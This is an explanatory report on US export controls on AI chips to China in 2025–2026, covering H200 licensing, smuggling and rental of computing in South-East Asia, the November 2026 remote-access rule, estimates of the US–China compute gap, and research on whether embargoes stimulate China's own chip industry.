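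On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. By TPP, the government's measure of computing power, the H200 equals the H100 and is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. It also has more memory than the H100. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, fell just within these limits.

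The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a press release of 19 November, revealed that companies had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 approved for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. These four companies, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, account for 31% of the approved chips.

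By May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The H200 had been on sale elsewhere since 2024, so even the first legal buyers in China waited about two years.

From mid-2025, Chinese policy as well as American rules limited China's access to American AI chips. China discourages and restricts purchases of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, though in 2026 officials made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Any estimate of the American embargo's effect on China in 2026 therefore includes chips that Beijing didn't want its companies to buy.

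### How many chips smugglers brought in

Estimates of smuggling usually measure computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative journalism have documented nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end. The rest of the range depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can observe directly.

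The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in an October 2026 report that smuggled chips made up about 22% of China's AI computing power in 2026. The Wall Street Journal cites the report in an article that appears in Mint as *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Customs data offer a partial check on Epoch's estimate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Similar mismatches exposed goods that disappeared on their way to Central Asia after 2022. The $3.2 billion gap may not consist entirely of smuggled chips, but if it did, it would represent about 107,000 chips at $30,000 each, a sixth of Epoch's median. That price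 is realistic, since C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese institutions at a total of $1.7 million.

Criminal cases cover much less:

- An American indictment alleges that one company bought at least $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers and sent them to China. The case is continuing.
- On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that a network had exported or tried to export.
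- Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. Their final destination was unclear.

The two American cases total $670 million, or about 22,000 chips at $30,000 each, which is 3% of Epoch's median estimate. The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation but have not shown that Megaspeed's chips went to China, and some of the suspicion concerns renting rather than smuggling.

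The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, one of them for all of South-East Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

### Renting computers in Johor

A Chinese company that rents time on a computer in Malaysia never takes possession of a chip. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover "the service of providing computational capacity", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The October 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not mention renting. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited such rentals, along with chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

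Data centres for Chinese customers multiplied across South-East Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became the main hub. Epoch AI tracks overseas computing power at sites with links to Chinese tenants, and three data centres in Johor hold 94% of it, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026.

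ChinaTalk estimates that rented computers supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the portion suitable for training the most advanced models, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. IFP puts the rented share of the total at 24%. IFP expects rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site.

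Chinese customers can rent the same chips American companies use, including Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia may not sell Blackwell chips to China at all. But the US government can interrupt the rental service.

Some in Washington saw that as a reason to allow renting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that officials may have deliberately left renting unrestricted because it let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American technology, and allowed the government to threaten to cut off their access later.

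### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the threat on 16 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force three days later. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, though BIS belongs to the Commerce Department.

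Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre, in any country outside the United States, now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that significant means more than 12 million TPP in total:

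12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Data centres that operate as a single network count together. The limit is low but still allows useful work. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 2.7 times as much TPP as the limit. With 758 such chips, the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 would take about five months instead of two, if the work divided equally well. The newest models need far more computing than V3 did.

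The other main provisions are these:

- A data centre that already provides this much computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.
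- Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.
- Computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, needs no licence.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule restores a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions between companies the government has already approved.

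BIS also claims that the October 2023 wording already covered renting. If so, many operators in South-East Asia had been breaking the law for three years while following the Bureau's published advice. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which suggests that the Bureau doubted its own authority. A court may have to decide whether the wording covered renting.

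The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a sale to a local company is not an export, so a Chinese firm could rent computers in Virginia. The exemption for recommender systems may also be wider than it looks. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company with a leading short-video platform. That company is probably ByteDance, which both ranks videos with AI and builds advanced models. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said the exemption could be "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

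The rule had an effect before its first deadline. Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. The day after the rule took effect, the data-centre company Damac, which works with Alibaba, gave up a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia that it had announced four days earlier. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

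ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given supply of computers for advanced training. In its model, each additional 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require the rule to stop more than half. Whether it does depends on how many licences BIS grants and what happens to the chips already in Malaysia. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some small companies with only Chinese customers might prefer to smuggle the chips into China, which would turn rented capacity into smuggled capacity. Observers also doubt the government's resolve, because President Trump helped Jensen Huang, who has long argued for selling more to China, return as Nvidia's chief executive days after the rule appeared.

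### China's share of the world's AI computing

Estimates of the gap between China and the United States vary by a factor of nearly three. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, or about 2.5 million H100 equivalents based on Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. IFP's October estimate was 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of that on American-designed chips.

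*China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, states that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the ratio at about 6 or 7 in 2027. The sixteenfold figure must count something narrower than IFP's total of 4.6 million for China, because 16 times that total would be 74 million, far more than the 20 million Epoch counted worldwide in the spring plus the 23 million Nvidia is making this year. ServerNews describes the sixteenfold figure as a comparison of computing for training. Rhodium's figure is the better guide to everything Chinese companies can use, because it includes what they rent and smuggle.

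Nvidia's accounts allow a rough guess at what China would have had without the controls. If Chinese buyers had kept their 21% share, they would get 4.8 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia in 2026, slightly more than IFP thinks China has accumulated from every source. A similar share of Nvidia's earlier sales, plus China's own chips, would bring the total to perhaps 8 or 9 million. IFP expects China to reach that level at the end of 2027, so the delay in quantity is about a year. The estimate generously assumes that Chinese companies could have paid for the chips and that Beijing would have let them buy them.

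The controls did little to delay China's access to fast chips. Chinese buyers had the A800 within a month of the first rule and a chip that matched the H100's arithmetic speed about five months later. Since then, they have gained access to the newest chips through rental and smuggling, in smaller numbers and at greater risk.

### Models six months behind

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Researchers in both countries gave the Wall Street Journal a similar figure.

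The lag in computing is longer. The formula that links a delay to a performance gap can be applied here, assuming that installed AI computing doubles every seven months, which is roughly its recent pace. A sixfold gap then means a lag of

7 × log₂ 6 ≈ 18 months

A lag of six and a half months would correspond to America having only about 1.9 times the computing power of Chinese model makers, but it has about six times as much. Chinese models are therefore better than their makers' computing power would predict.

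Several things could explain the difference. A company that is behind can copy methods the leader had to discover, without spending computing on the leader's failed experiments. It can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, though the committee is a political body arguing for new restrictions. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation.

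Chinese companies probably developed these models on American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from indirect signs, in a post on X, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software. If DePue is right, the six-month lag is weak evidence of what Chinese companies could do without American chips, and V5 will be better evidence.

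### Whether a shortage of chips is enough

The case for the controls is that they limit how many chips China has. David Feith, a former White House official, told Congress that training larger models, running more experiments and serving more users all take vast numbers of chips. IFP estimates that Huawei will add only 1 to 2% as much advanced computing as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* similarly says that Chinese chips have often been good value but available only in smaller numbers. On this view, six months is a misleading measure, because a single good model takes a fraction of a country's chips and the shortage appears when a company tries to serve hundreds of millions of people. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

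Critics answer that revenue depends on much else, including the Chinese practice of giving models away. Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, testified in April 2026 that Chinese companies are short of capital as well as chips. Chan also said that China is competing more on efficiency, on getting AI into use and on robots and other machines than on building the most powerful model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But Liang has a fund behind him, unlike most Chinese start-ups.

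*Beyond Chips*, a sceptical paper from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that adaptation and smuggling weaken controls over time. It cites DeepSeek and CoCom, whose restrictions delayed the Soviet bloc without stopping it. It also says the controls burden American firms and may reduce their market share. Every version of the chip rules up to 2026 fits this account. Nvidia had a compliant product on sale within months of each one, and by the end of 2026 American-designed chips that China had smuggled or rented supplied nearly half of its AI computing power.

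Supporters of the controls reply that this shows poor drafting and weak enforcement, which a government can correct. DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that the 2022 rule should have covered, and BIS left the rental loophole open for three years. They can also point out that the policy promised only a delay. Anthropic, an American AI company that would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, wants Washington to close the remaining gaps before 2028, when the company expects AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy.

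That date matters because people disagree about the value of a few months' lead. Some supporters of the controls expect AI systems to begin designing their successors soon, and then a small lead could become permanent. Huang and others consider this a normal step in the technology's development and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. If they are right about the pace, a delay of six months to a year has little lasting effect.

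Rhodium's scenarios suggest how much policy can still change the gap between the amount of American computing power and the total available to Chinese companies.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces the rental and smuggling rules and withdraws the H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

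Strict enforcement nearly doubles the gap in 2027. By 2030, the gap under strict enforcement could be from 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China's own factories can make.

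## Whether an embargo speeds up the target's own industry

Chinese companies now supply most of the AI chips sold in China, up from less than half in 2025. Many critics of the American export controls think the controls caused that rise, and that an embargo on a large country ends up building the industry it was meant to hold back. The argument dates back to at least 1996, when a US National Academies report on encryption warned that export controls could stimulate foreign competition (quoted in Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*).

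### How an embargo could defeat itself

The argument has four steps:

1. A company that cannot buy an American part orders one from a local maker whose product it had thought too poor to use.
2. The local maker earns money for research and improves its product by making more of it for a demanding customer.
3. The government decides that foreign suppliers are unreliable, raises its subsidies and presses other companies to buy at home.
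4. The American maker loses sales that would have paid for its next products, so its lead shrinks.

ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) makes a similar case against a wider retreat, arguing that it would give Chinese firms the scale to shape whole areas of technology. In their study of the chip controls, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch worry mainly about the fourth step. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites their study, along with a Brookings article suggesting that a shortage can itself speed up progress because engineers with few chips learn to use them more efficiently.

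The opposing view is that the target was already trying to make the product. If so, an embargo adds little motivation but takes away the foreign machines, parts and colleagues its engineers were learning from, so the engineers spend years reproducing things they could otherwise have bought.

Both views can be partly right, because an embargo can raise the effort a country puts into a technology and still lower what it achieves. Research spending and patent counts mostly measure effort, while sales, productivity and product quality are better measures of achievement.

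### China's plans before 2018

China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before the United States began listing Chinese companies in large numbers. According to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the Entity List in a year before 2018, and has added an average of 140 a year since.

In 2006 China adopted a fifteen-year science plan that aimed to cut its reliance on foreign technology to 30% or less by 2020 and funded large projects on chips and chipmaking equipment. In June 2014 the Chinese government issued guidelines for the chip industry, two months before the US Commerce Department privately told Intel to stop supplying Chinese supercomputers. That September China set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which raised 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion)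 to buy stakes in chip companies. In May 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that named ten priority sectors and set targets for Chinese makers to supply 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

Like the Sunway processors, these plans cannot be a response to later embargoes. They may be partly a response to earlier ones, because Western governments had restricted technology sales to China since the Cold War. The American actions against ZTE and Huawei probably had little influence even on the Big Fund's second round, which raised 204 billion yuan in 2019. Press reports had already put its size at up to 200 billion yuan in March 2018, six weeks before the ZTE ban. The third round, 344 billion yuan in 2024, is more likely to be a response, since it followed the much broader American rules of 2022.

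China's early plans fell well short of their targets. Market researchers estimate that factories in China made only about 16% of the chips the country bought in 2020, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. Chinese phone and computer makers bought chips abroad because they were better. The most plausible version of the backfire argument is therefore that the embargo sent these customers to Chinese chipmakers, which the state was already funding.

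### Companies that lost American imports in 2007

The strongest evidence that an embargo can stimulate research comes from an older and milder rule. In June 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS had removed 18 of the draft's 77 product codes after a review. Liu and colleagues followed 10,382 Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013, comparing those that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 with those that had imported only the removed ones.

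Compared with that group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the loss. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1%. Their patent applications rose by 41.3% overall and by 65.1% in the controlled technologies.

Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese firms that made the controlled goods and sold to the affected importers. These firms' patent applications in those technologies rose by 361%, or 0.07 applications a year for each firm. The starting level was very low, so the group went from about one application a year for every fifty firms to one for every eleven.

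There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. The affected firms did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% compared with the other group. When Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely on their earlier size, growth and research, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents was. The list of suppliers dates from 2014, seven years after the rule, so it would omit any local maker that had tried to replace an American product and failed by then.

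BIS also considered military importance, the amount the United States exported, and whether other countries sold the same goods when it chose the 18 products to remove, so the choice was not random. Electrical machinery was the largest group of controlled goods and was less common among the removed ones, and the 2006 science plan was directing money into electronics at the same time. Liu and colleagues checked whether state ownership, market concentration, trade or tariffs could explain their results, but they do not describe a similar check for research subsidies aimed at particular technologies.

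Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity.

### Companies on the Entity List

Studies of the Chinese firms that BIS has put on the Entity List reach different results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raises the share of its resources a company spends on research. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, by Hayakawa and Yang (2025), finds no change in research spending. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), finds that listed firms file fewer patents. Albertson and colleagues find that listed firms shrink.

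| Study | Entity List firms in the sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Other publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms, 2015–2022 | The most similar firms not on the list | Research spending unchanged, assets down about 6%, subsidies up about 23% |
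| Cao and colleagues | Up to 182 firms with patents, 2006–2021 | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms, 2012–2024 | 2,131 firms not on the list | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36% |

Research intensity is research spending divided by some measure of a company's size, so it also rises when the company shrinks. If a firm spends 100 on research and its assets fall from 1,000 to 940, its intensity rises by 6.4% although it spends no more on research. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that this explains the positive results of earlier studies. But a 6% fall in assets would account for less than half of a 16.58% rise in intensity, and the fall disappeared when they used a second statistical method. They could follow firms for only a year after the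 listing, which is too short to judge a research programme.

The rise in subsidies supports the third step of the backfire argument. But if research spending stayed the same while subsidies rose, the state money may only have replaced revenue the companies had lost.

Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and some of the study's estimates show an increase among other firms. This supports the view that an embargo does harm by cutting engineers off from better-informed colleagues. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, also finds less innovation in the short term among publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017, and attributes this partly to worse imported goods. Patents are an imperfect measure, because companies file them where they expect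 to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40% in restricted fields compared with a control group, and suggests that the shrinking American market was one reason.

The large falls that Albertson and colleagues found come from 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, because the rest had too little financial data. They could not see whether a company had moved business to a new firm under another name, as China's military university did when it bought goods after 2015. They found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listing does not usually put a firm out of business. But they included only firms with at least three years of data after listing, which would leave out any that closed sooner.

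Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after its 2019 listing than before, although Huawei is the usual example of a company that an embargo drove to do more research. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, the spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year. It had risen by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, and at that pace it would have reached about 206 billion yuan in 2022. Fast-growing companies tend to slow down anyway, so the embargo may not have caused the slowdown, but these figures do not show that it sped up Huawei's research.

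The gains seem to go mostly to the listed firms' suppliers. Cao and colleagues found modestly more patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields, and fewer in those that use the sanctioned fields' technology. In a 2026 summary, Han and colleagues report that American sanctions hurt the targeted firms and their customers, while the targeted firms' suppliers became more productive and more original in their inventions. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) used patents from both countries to measure how far their technologies had separated. For Chinese firms in general, separation brought more patents at first, but lower productivity and stock-market value after two to three years, according to *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

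### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines the effect on American suppliers. It identifies 156 publicly traded American companies whose Chinese customers BIS added to the Entity List or two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. Within 20 trading days of an announcement, the suppliers' shares had fallen 2.5% further than the wider market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion in all.

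Crosignani and colleagues compared the suppliers' accounts with those of companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Over three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, relative to the other companies. The suppliers did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the ones they lost.

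This confirms that sellers lose money, but the fourth step of the argument also requires them to cut research. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, and they found no significant fall in investment in buildings and equipment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. According to SCCEI, Han and colleagues found no detectable link between separation and American firms' innovation, although those firms lost about half as much stock-market value as the Chinese ones. ITIF warns of much greater damage in *Decoupling Risks* (2025), but its scenario assumes that American chip companies lose almost all of the Chinese market.

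The loss may matter little to a company with many other buyers, such as Nvidia. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Yet Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, while China's share of its revenue was falling. A company that makes specialised tools for a few dozen chip factories cannot replace a lost customer so easily.

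Some of the business that American firms lost went to other foreign suppliers instead of Chinese ones. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, as the backfire argument predicts, but that non-American companies already selling to them also gained revenue. ASML, for example, continued to sell lithography machines to Chinese companies for years after the United States restricted its own toolmakers. Such sales helped Chinese chipmakers do without Chinese tools.

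### Why a fair comparison is difficult

A fair test would compare China with an otherwise identical China that faced no embargo. Researchers instead compare firms on the Entity List with similar firms that are not on it, but the listed firms were different to begin with. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed. They also note that the United States mostly targeted semiconductors, artificial intelligence and self-driving vehicles, which are central to the Made in China 2025 plan. A firm in one of these fields might have done more research after 2018 because of the plan, the embargo, or both.

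The embargo affected unlisted firms too, so they are not a clean comparison either. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers became 50 to 75% more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently because they feared breaking the rules by accident or facing further controls. If an embargo cut research by 10% at listed firms and by 6% at the others, a study comparing them would report a fall of about 4%. It would also understate any stimulus from the embargo if the whole industry received more orders and subsidies.

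National totals avoid that problem, but they also reflect changes unrelated to an embargo. Chinese research was growing quickly in most fields, and *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) cites OECD data showing that China now spends more on research than the United States after adjusting for purchasing power.

A better test would compare industries with similar state support, only some of which faced an embargo. China came to lead the world in batteries and electric cars, another of the plan's priorities, without any comparable ban on foreign equipment. Subsidies can therefore work without an embargo. But advanced chips are harder to make than batteries, so slower progress in chips doesn't prove that the embargo held the chip industry back.

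Researchers would also need data on outcomes relevant to the embargo. For chipmaking, these include the share of chips that work, the cost per chip and the number a factory can produce, compared with forecasts made before the ban. Chinese companies publish little of this data, and many have reason to hide their progress.

### Effects that may take longer

American suppliers' share prices fall within days of an embargo. Chinese subsidies and some firms' inventories rise in the first year, and most of the changes in patents and productivity appear within about three years. Liu and colleagues found an increase in patents that grew over several years and lasted at least six, which suggests that short studies miss part of the stimulus.

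The studies of the Entity List are too early to show whether the broad restrictions on chipmaking machines, imposed in October 2022, will produce a Chinese rival to the main foreign toolmakers. Their data end in 2024 at the latest, and building an industry takes longer than that. If a rival does emerge, the damage to foreign companies will probably come after 2030, when Chinese machines are good enough to sell abroad. A fall in American research might take as long to affect products.

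The lasting effect also depends on whether buyers return once the goods are available again. South Korean chipmakers were slow to return to Japanese hydrogen fluoride. China's government can make that choice for its companies, and it has discouraged them from buying American AI chips, which has protected the sales that Chinese chipmakers had gained.
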